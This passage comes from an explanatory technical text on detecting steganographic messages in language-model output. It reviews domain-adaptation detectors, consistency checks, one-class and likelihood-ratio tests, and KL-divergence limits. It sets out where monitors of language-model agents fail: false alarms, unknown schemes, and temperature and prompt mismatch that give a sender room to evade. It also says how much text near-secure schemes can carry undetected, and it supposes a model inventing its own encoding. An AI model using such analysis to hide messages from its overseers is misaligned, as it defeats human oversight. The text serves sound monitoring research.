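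If the general Llama detector monitored a million film-review sentences from the model behind the Discop test, and 100 of them contained a Discop message, it would catch about 76 of those and raise about 762,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 10,000 would be correct, the same rate as picking sentences at random. A higher threshold would reduce both numbers in proportion, and at the extremes, a detector that relies on whether text is machine-written would flag every sentence or none.

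Schemes that distort word choice more, such as Huffman coding, leave a trace even on a channel where ordinary text is also machine-written. But a detector trained on human covers may not have learned to recognize that trace, because machine writing was an easier clue. Low perplexity is also a doubtful sign of Huffman stegotext, since agents that run at a low temperature or with a short list of candidate words write very predictable text even without a hidden message.

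The problem is milder in channels between people. Suppose a model like the one in the Discop test wrote 10% of a million innocent messages and people wrote the rest. If the detector flagged 76% of the model's messages and 5% of the people's, it would raise about 124,000 false alarms. Around three in five would be for messages from people who had only used a language model.

### A test with three classes

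The Discop experiment compared stegotext with human text, and the range-coding experiment compared it with ordinary model text. An experiment with human text, ordinary model text and stegotext would show how much a detector's results depend on hidden messages rather than on machine-written text in general.

The simplest version needs no new training. A researcher takes an existing detector and measures the share it flags of human texts (h), ordinary model texts (m) and stegotexts from the same model (s). The gap that a two-class benchmark rewards then splits into two parts:

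s − h = (m − h) + (s − m).

The part m − h comes from machine writing, and s − m comes from the hidden message. These invented figures show how different the same benchmark result can look:

| Human text flagged | Ordinary model text flagged | Stegotext flagged | What the detector recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 76% | Machine writing only |
| 5% | 40% | 76% | Some of each |
| 5% | 5% | 76% | Traces of the hidden message |

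If the argument above is right, Discop should produce the result in the top row. Bai and colleagues released their code and trained models, so checking this should require little more than generating a few thousand new sentences.

A fuller version would train a detector on all three classes and report how often it confuses ordinary model text with stegotext. Both kinds of model text need the same prompts, settings and rule for ending a text. The researcher should include Huffman coding as a positive control, because if the detector can't find even that trace, its failures on other schemes are uninformative. A distribution-preserving scheme serves as the negative control. If the detector separates its output from ordinary model text, the two probably differ in something other than word choice, such as length.

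Tests on a held-out scheme should report the gap s − m at a fixed, low value of m. Repeating the test with a second language model would show whether the gap persists when a different model generates the text. Each class also needs to be large. With 1,000 texts in each class and flag rates near 76%, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 4 points between ordinary model text and stegotext. That is as much as ADG's measured trace could add in a text the length of a film review. With 10,000 texts in each class, the difference chance can produce falls to about 1 point.

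## Methods for adapting a detector to unseen text and schemes

A monitor may be able to adapt an existing detector to a new channel without labelling any texts from that channel. In domain adaptation, the monitor has labelled texts from the old source and unlabelled texts from the new one, such as intercepted messages, any of which could be a stegotext. In domain generalization, the monitor has only the old, labelled texts and must prepare the detector without any texts from the new channel.

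The text experiments below, like most cross-domain tests, change the collection of texts but keep the embedding scheme the same. Some papers use "domain" more broadly. *Adaptive Domain-Invariant Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Linguistic Steganalysis* (2024), for example, uses "domain mismatch" for a change in either the type of text or the scheme.

### Making two collections look alike

A neural detector converts each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its final layer draws a boundary between the representations of covers and stegotexts. If the representations of tweets lie in a different region from those of news articles, a boundary learned from news may not separate cover tweets from stego tweets correctly. One remedy is to retrain the network so that the representations of tweets and news articles overlap.

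This requires a measure of how far apart the collections are. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a function k that is large for similar representations and small for dissimilar ones:

MMD² = (average k between pairs of old texts) + (average k between pairs of new texts) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new text).

With a suitable k, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The network then learns to minimise

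classification error on the old texts + weight × MMD² between old and new texts.

The first term keeps the detector accurate on texts with known labels. The second, which needs no labels, trains it to drop features that differ between the collections. According to *REED* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 method MDA brought this approach to text steganalysis.

SANet, the method in the 2024 paper on domain-invariant features, adds a second distance called CORAL, which compares how pairs of features vary together. This can differ between two collections even when every feature has the same average in both. SANet also has a small network that weights features according to the gap between the two collections.

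Both distances compare whole collections, because the monitor doesn't know which new texts are stegotexts. If half the old texts are stegotexts and nearly all the new ones are covers, the collections can overlap fully only if about half the new covers are placed among the old stegotexts, where the detector would flag them. The benchmarks below avoid this problem because half of their new texts are stegotexts.

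### Training on the detector's own guesses

A detector can also learn from its own predictions on the new texts, called pseudo-labels. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-label Based Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Text Steganalysis*, do this with a method called PDTS:

1. Train a detector on the labelled old texts.
2. Run it on the unlabelled new texts and rank them by its confidence.
3. Treat its predictions for the most confident texts as true labels, and train on them.
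4. Repeat with a larger number of texts each time.

Starting with a few texts matters because the first predictions contain many errors, which the detector would also learn. "Zero-shot" in the title means that the detector gets no labelled texts from the new collection, though the embedding scheme may be one it has already seen.

Luo and colleagues used the Huffman version of RNN-Stega in every test and measured transfer in every direction among tweets, film reviews and news. At 1 bit per word, average accuracy was 86.5% for PDTS, 84.9% for SANet and 77.3% for MDA. At 5 bits per word, it was 76.4%, 74.2% and 69.6%, respectively.

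Adaptation accounts for less than half of the lead over MDA. Without the pseudo-label stage, the same network still averaged 84.4% at 1 bit per word without using any text from the new collection. Pseudo-labels therefore added about 2 points, and SANet beat this unadapted network by only half a point. The gain from pseudo-labels was almost 6 points from film reviews to news, but only 0.3 points from either collection to tweets.

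The MDA figures are also doubtful. All twelve of its accuracies at 1 and 2 bits per word match multiples of 1/96 rounded to four decimals. This would be expected from a test on 96 texts, but not on the 2,000 the paper describes. If the test used only 96 texts, chance alone could move each figure by about 8 points in either direction.

*Class-Aware Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Linguistic Steganalysis* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents CADA, a method that combines pseudo-labels with adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to identify whether a text's representation comes from the old or the new collection. The feature extractor, the part of the detector that produces the representations, is trained to make the discriminator fail. If this succeeds, the representations of the two collections become hard to tell apart.

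A discriminator can fail to tell new texts from old ones even when the new covers overlap with the old stegotexts, a problem the CADA paper calls class misalignment. CADA therefore adds a distance measure that draws covers towards covers and stegotexts towards stegotexts. It then fine-tunes the detector on a growing set of pseudo-labelled texts, giving more weight to confident predictions and balancing the two classes. *Domain Adaptational Steganographic Text Detection Using Few-Shot Adversary-Refinement Framework* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also trains its few-shot detector adversarially, but warns that such training can push different classes closer together.

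Selecting equal numbers of pseudo-labelled texts from each class makes sense if the new collection is roughly balanced, but not if stegotexts are rare, as in the social-media setting that Liu and colleagues study. Suppose a monitor has 10,000 new texts, ten of them stegotexts, and selects 500 pseudo-labelled texts from each class. At least 490 of the 500 texts labelled as stegotexts would be covers, and fine-tuning on them would make the detector flag more texts like them.

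### Moving the texts instead of retraining the detector

REED, which Lei and colleagues published in May 2026, leaves the trained detector unchanged and edits each text's representation just before the final layer. It has one version for each of the two settings.

When unlabelled new texts are available, REED averages the representations of the old texts (μₛ) and the new ones (μₜ), and subtracts the difference from every new text's representation z:

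edited z = z − α(μₜ − μₛ).

The number α controls the strength of the edit, and Lei and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose a detector gives each text a single number, with old covers at 0, old stegotexts at 2, and the decision boundary at 1. If the new collection shifts everything by 1.5, new covers lie at 1.5 and new stegotexts at 3.5, so the detector flags every new text as a stegotext, including the covers.

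If half the texts in each collection are stegotexts, the old average is 1 and the new one is 2.5. Subtracting the difference of 1.5 puts covers back at 0 and stegotexts at 2, and the detector works again. But if the new texts are all covers, their average is 1.5, so the estimated shift is only 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 moves the covers to 1, which is on the boundary.

Real texts vary around these positions. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the results are:

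| Stegotexts among the new texts | Estimated shift | Position of covers after editing | Covers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.98 | 48% |
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1%, no editing | – | 1.50 | 84% |

With 1% stegotexts, the edit helps, but the detector still flags nearly half of all covers. If nearly all the new texts are covers, the monitor can fix this by comparing their average with that of the old covers alone. The estimated shift is then 1.52, covers land at −0.02, and the false-alarm rate returns to about 2%. The monitor only has to know that stegotexts are rare, which is usually a safe assumption.

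Lei and colleagues estimated the shift from 1,000 old and 1,000 new texts under a balanced protocol, which is the favourable case in the first row of the table. Accuracy generally peaked with α near 1, and stronger edits could reduce it. That result may also depend on the balance, since the right α would be 3 in the example with no stegotexts.

### What the shift achieved

Lei and colleagues tested five schemes (arithmetic coding, Huffman coding, ADG, Meteor and iMEC) on the usual collections of tweets, film reviews and news. For each scheme and collection, they used 10,000 covers and 10,000 stegotexts for training and 1,000 of each for testing. Moving a detector from each collection to each of the others gives six tests per scheme. They applied the edit on top of SANet and CADA, and the table shows average accuracy over the six tests.

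| Scheme | SANet | SANet with REED | CADA | CADA with REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 72.7% | 73.4% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Huffman coding | 73.1% | 72.3% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| ADG | 61.0% | 66.9% | 53.2% | 65.8% |
| Meteor | 74.8% | 75.1% | 66.2% | 73.0% |
| iMEC | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% |
| Average | 69.3% | 70.9% | 63.9% | 69.5% |

REED helped most on ADG, where CADA was weakest, adding almost 13 points to a result close to chance. This suggests that CADA had left a large, fairly uniform gap between the collections, which is odd for a method designed to close such gaps. Lei and colleagues suggest that aligning collections competes with separating classes, which may leave part of the gap in place, especially at the high payloads they used (about 2.5 to 5.4 bits per word). CADA may also have performed below its best in the rerun.

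### With no texts from the new channel

Without new texts, nobody can estimate the shift. REED's second version uses only the old texts. It finds the direction from the average cover, μ₀, to the average stegotext, μ₁, and measures how far each new text lies along it:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

S(z) = (z − μ₀) · v

edited z = z + λS(z)v.

Here v has length 1, and λ controls the strength. The edit stretches differences along the old cover-to-stegotext direction and leaves all others alone.

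In one dimension, this has the same effect as lowering the detector's threshold. With covers at 0 and λ = 5, every position is multiplied by 6, so a text at 0.2 moves to 1.2 and crosses the boundary at 1. Lowering the boundary to 1/6 instead would give the same decisions.

Stretching can therefore help when a new collection shifts texts towards the cover side. If new covers lie at −1.5 and new stegotexts at 0.5, the detector misses every stegotext. Stretching moves the stegotexts to 3 and the covers to −9, so the detector can tell them apart. If the shift is in the other direction and covers lie at 1.5, stretching moves them to 9, further into the range the detector labels as stegotext.

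Lei and colleagues applied the edit to a plain BERT detector fine-tuned on the old collection. Average accuracy over all five schemes rose from 70.73% to 71.87%, and average F1 rose from 66.06% to 73.36%. A lower threshold would produce this pattern of a large rise in F1 with little change in accuracy.

The published figures also make it possible to work out the two kinds of error. On a test set that is half stegotexts, with accuracy A,

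detection rate = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

false-alarm rate = detection rate − 2A + 1.

Applying this to each of the 30 tests and averaging gives:

| Scheme | λ | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, edited | Stegotexts caught, plain → edited | Covers flagged, plain → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 5.0 | 69.9% | 74.8% | 51% → 73% | 11% → 24% |
| Huffman coding | 2.4 | 70.7% | 76.9% | 49% → 78% | 8% → 24% |
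| ADG | 0.4 | 69.3% | 69.5% | 55% → 80% | 16% → 41% |
| Meteor | 0.2 | 76.9% | 74.0% | 81% → 93% | 27% → 45% |
| iMEC | 0.1 | 66.8% | 64.1% | 71% → 75% | 37% → 47% |
| Average | – | 70.7% | 71.9% | 61% → 80% | 20% → 36% |

The edited detectors catch more stegotexts but flag almost twice as many covers, and the false-alarm rate rose in 27 of the 30 tests. On a million innocent messages, the average detector's false alarms would rise from about 200,000 to 360,000. F1 on a balanced test obscures this increase, because a program that flagged every text would score 66.7%, slightly more than the plain detector's average.

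Accuracy improved clearly only for arithmetic and Huffman coding, where the plain detector missed about half the stegotexts. For iMEC, accuracy fell by almost 3 points and F1 by about 1. Lei and colleagues suggest that the direction learned from iMEC texts reflects the topics and vocabulary of the old collection more than the embedding, because iMEC is designed to leave little trace.

Lei and colleagues used LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to generate the stegotexts for arithmetic coding, Huffman coding and ADG, but used GPT-2 for Meteor and iMEC. The covers came from the original collections, so any difference between schemes may be partly due to the model that generated the stegotexts.

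The plain detector did worst under arithmetic coding when it was trained on news and tested on film reviews. Its accuracy was 50.10%, and it flagged about 13% of both stegotexts and covers. The same detector reached only 55.20% on tweets. Text length is one possible cause, because the arithmetic-coded news texts averaged about 15 words and the news covers 19. But the detector had not simply learned to flag short texts, since it would then have flagged most tweets, and it flagged few of them.

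Editing raised accuracy on the film reviews to 62.95%. False alarms fell in this test, as in two others, so the edit did more than lower the detection threshold there. In a space with many dimensions, the edit also gives the cover-to-stegotext direction more weight relative to everything else the final layer uses. SANet, which learned from unlabelled film reviews, reached 73.85% accuracy.

That is a good result for adaptation, but not a typical one. Averaged over all schemes, the plain BERT detector scored 70.73%, higher than SANet (69.30%) and CADA (63.89%), although both of those used texts from the new collection. SANet with REED was only 0.2 points ahead of the plain detector. These results suggest that a monitor should compare any adaptation method with a well-trained ordinary detector. They do not prove that alignment is useless, because the networks and training procedures differ.

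### Making the detector more confident

Test-time adaptation updates a detector while it is classifying new texts. TTALS, a 2024 method, does this by minimising entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the detector gives a text probability p of being a stegotext, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a prediction is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The method assumes that a good decision boundary runs between groups of texts rather than through one, so moving the boundary until most predictions are confident may put it in the right place.

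Reducing the entropy of a detector's predictions can make it more confident in wrong answers. If it gives a stegotext a 0.4 probability of being a stegotext, reducing the entropy pushes that probability towards 0. The detector can also reach zero entropy by classifying every text as a cover, or every text as a stegotext, with certainty.

When Lei and colleagues updated their plain BERT detector once per batch of new texts, its average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 59.4% and its average F1 from 66.1% to 41.4%. The updated detector seems to have collapsed in both directions, sometimes labelling most texts as covers and sometimes as stegotexts. In the transfer from news to film reviews with arithmetic coding, it caught only about 2% of stegotexts. In the transfer from news to tweets with ADG, it flagged 98% of stegotexts but also 82% of covers. The update improved accuracy in only three of 30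 tests, by less than a percentage point each time.

Entropy minimization did poorly here, but this was not quite a test of TTALS. TTALS starts from a pre-trained language model that hasn't been trained on labelled old texts, while Lei and colleagues started from a trained detector so that every method had the same starting point. A different learning rate or a rule to prevent one-sided predictions might also have avoided the collapse.

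### Why these methods may not help with a new scheme

Lei and colleagues trained and tested each REED detector on the same scheme, so their results are no direct evidence about scheme mismatch. They had stegotexts from five schemes in each of three collections, so they could have run each of the 15 plain detectors on the other four schemes in the same collection. That would have given 60 tests of scheme transfer with no further training.

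The second version of REED also assumes that the monitor knows the scheme. Lei and colleagues chose a separate strength λ for each scheme by searching between 0 and 10 in steps of 0.1. The chosen values range from 0.1 for iMEC to 5.0 for arithmetic coding. A monitor facing an unknown scheme would not know which value to use, and one fifty times too large could cause many false alarms. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing λ without data from the new domain is an open problem.

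A two-dimensional version of the earlier example shows a more basic difficulty. Old covers lie at (0, 0) and old stegotexts at (2, 0). The detector uses only the first coordinate, because the second never helped it in training. A new scheme moves texts along the second axis, so its stegotexts lie at (0, 2). The first coordinate is 0 for both covers and new stegotexts, so the detector classifies them all as covers.

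Subtracting a fixed shift can't repair this, because it moves both groups by the same amount, so their first numbers stay equal. It can also make the detector worse. If half the new texts are stegotexts, the old texts average (1, 0) and the new ones average (0, 1). Subtracting the difference moves covers to (1, −1) and new stegotexts to (1, 1), which puts both groups on the boundary. About half of the covers would then become false alarms, even though the covers had not changed.

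REED's second version has no effect here because it stretches only the first axis, where both groups lie at 0. Pseudo-labels do not help either, because the detector would confidently label the new stegotexts as covers and then train on those labels. Nothing in entropy minimization would make the detector use the second axis.

Adaptation is more likely to help when a new scheme also moves texts some way along the first axis. If its stegotexts lie at (0.6, 2), a lower threshold would catch many of them, and the stretching edit could help for the same reason. This may well happen with related schemes such as arithmetic coding and ADG, which transferred well in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. In that case, though, adaptation only makes better use of what the detector had already learned about the new scheme.

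### Detecting the mismatch and withholding a verdict

A monitor that can't adapt a detector reliably may still be able to tell that the detector isn't working. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías developed a way to do this for images that doesn't require knowing which of the new images contain messages.

One method is to train two classifiers. The first distinguishes covers from stego images. The second is trained on the same images after a new random message has been hidden in each, so it learns to distinguish images containing one message (the former covers) from images containing two (the former stego images).

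For each image under investigation, the monitor hides a further message in a copy and checks whether the answers fit together:

- If the first classifier calls the original a cover, the second should find one message in the copy. If the first calls it a stego image, the second should find two.
- The second classifier should never find two messages in the original.
- The first classifier should never call the copy a cover, since the monitor has just put a message in it.

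An image that breaks any of these rules is inconsistent, and the monitor withholds a verdict on it. The share of inconsistent images also gives an estimate of the error rate. If the classifier is merely guessing on some images, it will get about half of those right by luck, so

predicted error = inconsistent images / (2 × all images).

Lerch-Hostalot and Megías trained classifiers on images from the BOSS contest, with the HILL scheme at 0.4 bits per pixel. They tested the classifiers on 5,000 covers and 5,000 stego images from each of BOSS, BOWS2 (from a watermarking contest) and ALASKA.

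| Test collection | True error | Predicted error | Verdicts withheld | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 25.2% | 25.2% | 50% | 14.8% |
| BOWS2 | 43.3% | 44.3% | 89% | 64.3% |
| ALASKA | 48.3% | 47.6% | 95% | 43.9% |

The predictions are accurate. In a smaller test, they were also accurate for a neural detector moved from BOSS to ALASKA, which had a predicted error of 38.3% and a true error of 38.4%.

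Withholding individual verdicts works well only when the collections match. On BOSS, it reduced the error from 25% to 15% but left half the images without a verdict. On BOWS2, the remaining verdicts were worse than guessing, because the classifiers' predictions were consistent even for many covers they mistook for stego images. A monitor who sees 89% inconsistency should therefore distrust the whole batch, including the images that received verdicts.

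The predicted error also can't be used as a false-alarm rate, because it estimates the error on a balanced batch and can never exceed 50%. When Lerch-Hostalot and Megías tested only the 5,000 BOWS2 covers, the classifier wrongly flagged 83% of them, while the predicted error was 41%. A prediction that high is enough to warn a monitor that something is badly wrong, but not to estimate how many innocent people the classifier would accuse.

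The prediction also depends on hiding the extra messages with the sender's scheme and roughly the sender's payload. For test images with 0.4 bits per pixel, training at 0.2 bits gave a predicted error of 42.0%, but the true error was 28.5%. Training at 0.6 bits gave a predicted error of 18.0% and a true error of 28.2%. Underestimating the error is more dangerous because it makes the detector appear better than it is.

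Lerch-Hostalot and Megías suggest that inconsistencies can also reveal a scheme the classifier can't model accurately, but they always used the same scheme for training and testing. The two-dimensional example shows how an unknown scheme could go undetected. The first classifier labels a stegotext at (0, 2) as a cover. Adding a message with the known scheme moves it to (2, 2), where the first classifier detects a message and the second detects only one. These outputs are all consistent, even though the original stegotext was misclassified as a cover.

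The check is also impractical for generated text. A monitor can hide a second message in an image by changing a few more pixels, and the check could work for synonym substitution too. But arithmetic coding and similar schemes write a new text and can't add a message to an existing one. For generated text, a monitor could instead measure the distance between the old covers and the new traffic, using MMD or a discriminator like CADA's, and withhold all verdicts if the distance is too large.

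Such an alarm would respond mainly to changes in the covers, because stegotexts are rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 comes from a new scheme that moves it by 2 along the second axis. The average of all texts then moves by 0.002. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a monitor would have to average about 62,500 texts to bring the standard error down to the size of this shift.

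## Detectors trained only on ordinary text, and the statistical limit

Every adaptation method described so far starts from a detector trained on stegotexts from known schemes. A one-class detector is trained only on cover texts and flags whatever departs from them. Every scheme is equally new to it because its training data includes no stegotexts.

### Drawing a boundary around the covers

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a detector trained on a known scheme's stegotexts at (2, 0) missed a new scheme's stegotexts at (0, 2). A one-class detector draws a circle around the covers at (0, 0), and both kinds of stegotext lie outside it.

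If texts vary around these positions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, a circle of radius 1.5 contains 99% of the covers and excludes about 87% of the stegotexts from either scheme. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector trained on the known scheme catches 95% of that scheme's stegotexts but only 1% of the new scheme's.

A one-class detector catches fewer stegotexts as it measures more features that the embedding scheme doesn't change. Suppose the monitor measures 100 features instead of two, and each scheme still changes only one of them. The covers now vary in 100 directions, so a sphere that contains 99% of them has to be much wider, and only about 11% of the stegotexts fall outside it. A detector trained on labelled stegotexts learns to ignore the 99 useless features, but a one-class detector can't, because its training data contains no stegotexts to show which features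 a hidden message changes.

Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid built an early detector of this type for images. Lyu and Farid, in *Steganalysis Using Color Wavelet Statistics and One-Class Support Vector Machines*, describe each image with 216 numbers, map these into a space with more dimensions, and look for the smallest sphere there that contains nearly all the training covers. Formally, the method chooses a centre c and a radius r that minimise

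r² + (1/(nν)) × Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ r² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here φ(xᵢ) is the position of cover i among n covers, ξᵢ is the amount by which it lies outside the sphere, and ν controls how many covers may lie outside it. A single sphere usually contains a lot of empty space where stego images can lie. Lyu and Farid therefore divide the covers into groups, fit a sphere to each, and flag an image only if it lies outside all of them.

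### What this achieved on images

Lyu and Farid trained their detector on 32,000 photographs and tested it on 8,000 others, along with 40,000 stego images from five hiding programs. They compared it with two ordinary classifiers, one trained on stego images from Jsteg and the other on stego images from Jsteg and F5. All three flagged at most 1% of clean images. The table gives the share of stego images each one detected when the messages were largest.

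| Hiding program | Trained on Jsteg | Trained on Jsteg and F5 | One-class, four spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jsteg | 95.2% | 92.4% | 65.7% |
| Outguess | 76.3% | 78.6% | 62.5% |
| F5 | 48.1% | 69.7% | 51.4% |
| Jphide | 38.9% | 64.4% | 58.3% |
| Steghide | 52.6% | 79.6% | 42.4% |

Lyu and Farid conclude that the one-class detector generalizes more consistently than the classifier trained only on Jsteg. Its detection rate does vary less across programs, but both detectors averaged 54% on the four programs that were new to the Jsteg classifier. The classifier trained on both Jsteg and F5 beat the one-class detector by 6 to 37 percentage points on all three programs that were new to it. Adding a second scheme to the training set therefore helped more than training without any schemes.

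With the smallest messages, the one-class detector caught 12% to 15% of the images from each program. Both classifiers caught fewer, except on Jsteg, where the classifier trained only on Jsteg caught 16%. The one-class detector's advantage is hard to trust because its single-sphere version flagged about 15% of Steghide images with both 18.8-kilobyte and 0.3-kilobyte messages, but only 0.1% of clean images. A detector that responded to the message should catch far fewer images when the message is 60 times smaller, so this one may have responded to some other change Steghide made when it rewrote the image file.

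Lyu and Farid (2006), in *Steganalysis Using Higher-Order Image Statistics*, repeated the comparison with 432 features and six spheres. This time the rival classifier was trained on all five programs, so the comparison shows how much knowing the schemes helped. The false-alarm rate was again about 1%.

| Message size (share of capacity) | Classifier that knew the schemes | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|
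| 100% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| 78% | 64.5% | 61.5% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 5.4% |

A loss of 1 to 7 points is small for a detector trained without stego images. However, Lyu and Farid say they used stego images to choose the settings of all their classifiers, so even the one-class detector probably benefited from some knowledge of the schemes. The averages also cover large differences between embedding programs. At full capacity, the one-class detector caught 92% of the images from the easiest program and 64% from the hardest.

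These programs are very old, and F5 and its contemporaries leave much larger traces than recent designs. The one-class detectors that followed the −F5 failure also did worse on known schemes.

### Testing a text against the model that wrote it

For generated text, a monitor may be able to compute the exact probability of every token, which is much better than estimating from a collection of covers what ordinary output looks like. The operator of a group of language-model agents, for example, often has both the model and the prompts needed to do this.

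Let pₜ be the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears at position t. Its surprisal, −log₂ pₜ, is 1 bit for a token with probability one half and grows as the token becomes less likely. The model's distribution at that position also determines the average surprisal to expect, Hₜ (the entropy), and its variance, Vₜ. The monitor adds up the differences between actual and expected surprisal and scales the result:

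z = Σ (−log₂ pₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ Vₜ).

For the model's ordinary output, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and in a long text it roughly follows a bell curve. Flagging every text with z above 2.58 or below −2.58 gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Unlike perplexity alone, z accounts for some passages being naturally harder to predict than others.

In the weather example, the surprisals of "fine", "cold", "wet" and "grim" are 1, 2, 2.74 and 3.32 bits. The mean is 1.74 bits per word and the variance is 0.69, so the surprisals of 100 independent words should total about 174 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.3.

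| Type of text | Average total surprisal | Average z | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover text | 174 bits | 0 | about 1% |
| Fixed-length coding | 226 bits | 6.3 | over 99.9% |
| Two likeliest words only | 150 bits | −2.9 | 69% |
| Huffman coding | 176 bits | 0.2 | 1.3% |

The likelihood test catches fixed-length coding, which uses too many rare words, and most texts from the two-word scheme, which uses none. The detector that counted rare words could catch only one of these schemes, because it had learned to flag either too many rare words or too few, but not both. The likelihood test flags both and needed no stegotexts to do so.

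Its failure on Huffman coding is familiar. Too few cases of "wet" and too many of "grim" nearly cancel in the total. To catch this, the monitor has to compare the whole distribution, for instance with Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

X² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

The expected counts in 100 words are 50, 25, 15 and 10. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this test catches only 3% or 4% of 100-word Huffman texts, but more than half of 1,000-word ones. Knowing that the sender used Huffman coding would let a monitor weight "wet" and "grim" optimally and catch about 10% of the shorter texts and 81% of the longer ones.

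In real text, the token distribution changes at every position, so the monitor can't just count words. One solution, borrowed from arithmetic coding, is to divide a line from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens at each position, in order of probability. The monitor then picks a random point within the segment for the token that appears. If the model sampled normally, these points spread evenly over the line, whatever the distributions were. If a scheme uses unlikely tokens too often, the points pile up at one end. The monitor can still miss a scheme that makes the same part of the line too common at some positions and too rare at others, because these distortions can cancel.

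Binoculars, the method for finding machine-written text described earlier, makes a related comparison between actual and expected predictability, but it doesn't use the prompt and has its own pair of models. It is hard to tell from published counts how often anyone has tried the exact version on stegotexts. For example, Yan and colleagues include only neural networks in their taxonomy of detection methods.

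### When the monitor doesn't know the prompt or settings

The likelihood test needs the probabilities that innocent agents actually sample from. If the monitor assumes a temperature of 1 but innocent agents run the weather model at 1.5, their texts average 191 bits per 100 words instead of 174, and the test flags about 30% of them. This is another case of cover-source mismatch, even though the test involves no training.

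Longer texts make false positives more common because the test becomes more sensitive to a change of temperature as well as to Huffman coding. At 1,000 words, it flags nearly every innocent text generated at the wrong temperature. The temperature change shifts the distribution by about 0.028 bits per word, nearly four times as much as Huffman coding does.

The monitor could allow for several temperatures by flagging a text only if it looks unusual at all of them. But as the temperature rises, the model's choices approach equal probabilities, which is what fixed-length coding produces. A monitor who accepts any temperature therefore can't flag fixed-length coding in this example. The problem is less extreme with real vocabularies, since almost nobody runs a model at such a high temperature, but every setting the monitor has to tolerate gives the sender some room to avoid being flagged.

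An unknown prompt causes the same problem. The word "grim" is surprising in a neutral weather report but expected if the prompt asked for a gloomy forecast. A new model version also changes the probabilities, and a monitor without access to a closed model's token probabilities can't run the test. If a language model invented the encoding itself, there may be no clean distribution to compare the text with.

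### A limit on every detector

All these error rates depend on which test the monitor chooses. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that doesn't. As *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) explains, he treated the monitor's task as a statistical test between two hypotheses, cover or stegotext, and measured security by the KL divergence between their distributions. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) writes the condition as

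D(P_S ‖ P_C) = Σ P_S(x) log (P_S(x) / P_C(x)) < ε,

where P_S(x) and P_C(x) are the probabilities of a text x among stegotexts and cover texts. A divergence of zero is perfect security. Some papers put the cover distribution first, which changes the value slightly. For Huffman coding in the weather example, the divergence is 0.0073 bits per word with covers first and 0.0074 with stegotexts first.

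The definition limits every detector because a detector only turns a text into a verdict, and no processing of a text can increase the divergence between the distributions of ordinary text and stegotext. The limit applies equally to a neural network with billions of parameters and a rule that counts rare words. It holds however many stegotexts the network was trained on, even if they came from the scheme it is trying to detect.

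Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into an accuracy. On a balanced test,

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ √( (ln 2 / 2) × D ),

where D is the divergence of the whole text in bits. For independent symbols, as *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) notes, the total is the divergence per symbol times their number. Under Huffman coding, 100 words thus have a divergence of about 0.73 bits, and no detector can label more than about 75% of such texts correctly. The best possible test, which uses the likelihood ratio, reaches about 69%, so the cap is fairly close but not exact.

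Accuracy on a balanced test makes the monitor's position look better than it is. If a detector has false-alarm rate a and detection rate b, then

b log₂(b/a) + (1 − b) log₂((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ D(P_S ‖ P_C).

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this limits detection of 100-word Huffman texts to about 22%, and the best possible test catches about 10%. Most monitors would need a false-alarm rate far below 1%, so they would catch even less.

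More text helps the monitor because the total divergence grows with every word. At 1,000 words, the best test labels about 94% of Huffman texts correctly. Beyond about 400 words, Pinsker's formula no longer gives a useful limit because its cap exceeds 100%. The words can come from one long text or ten short ones, provided the monitor knows that the same sender wrote them all and hid messages in all of them or none.

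The same calculation shows roughly how much text the better schemes could produce before they become detectable. With Yan and Murawaki's figures for GPT-2, the cap reaches 75% after about 370 tokens of arithmetic coding and 4,500 tokens of ADG. A detector would need the exact model and prompt, and the best possible test, to come near the cap, so trained classifiers could need much more text.

At zero divergence, no detector can exceed 50% accuracy, however long the text is. Three fine-tuned detectors scored near chance on range coding, which is consistent with this limit.

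Perfect security doesn't require a sender to give up much payload. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* shows that, without noise, a perfectly secure scheme can carry as many bits per symbol as the source's entropy. In the weather example, that is 1.743 bits per word, compared with 1.75 for Huffman coding, so Huffman coding's distortion gains the sender less than a hundredth of a bit per word. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives schemes that approach this limit for sources with finite memory, if they can hide the message in long blocks.

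### Security against monitors with limited computing power

Cachin's definition allows the monitor unlimited computing power. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a definition that covers only monitors with realistic resources. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* credits Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas with independently proposing such a definition.

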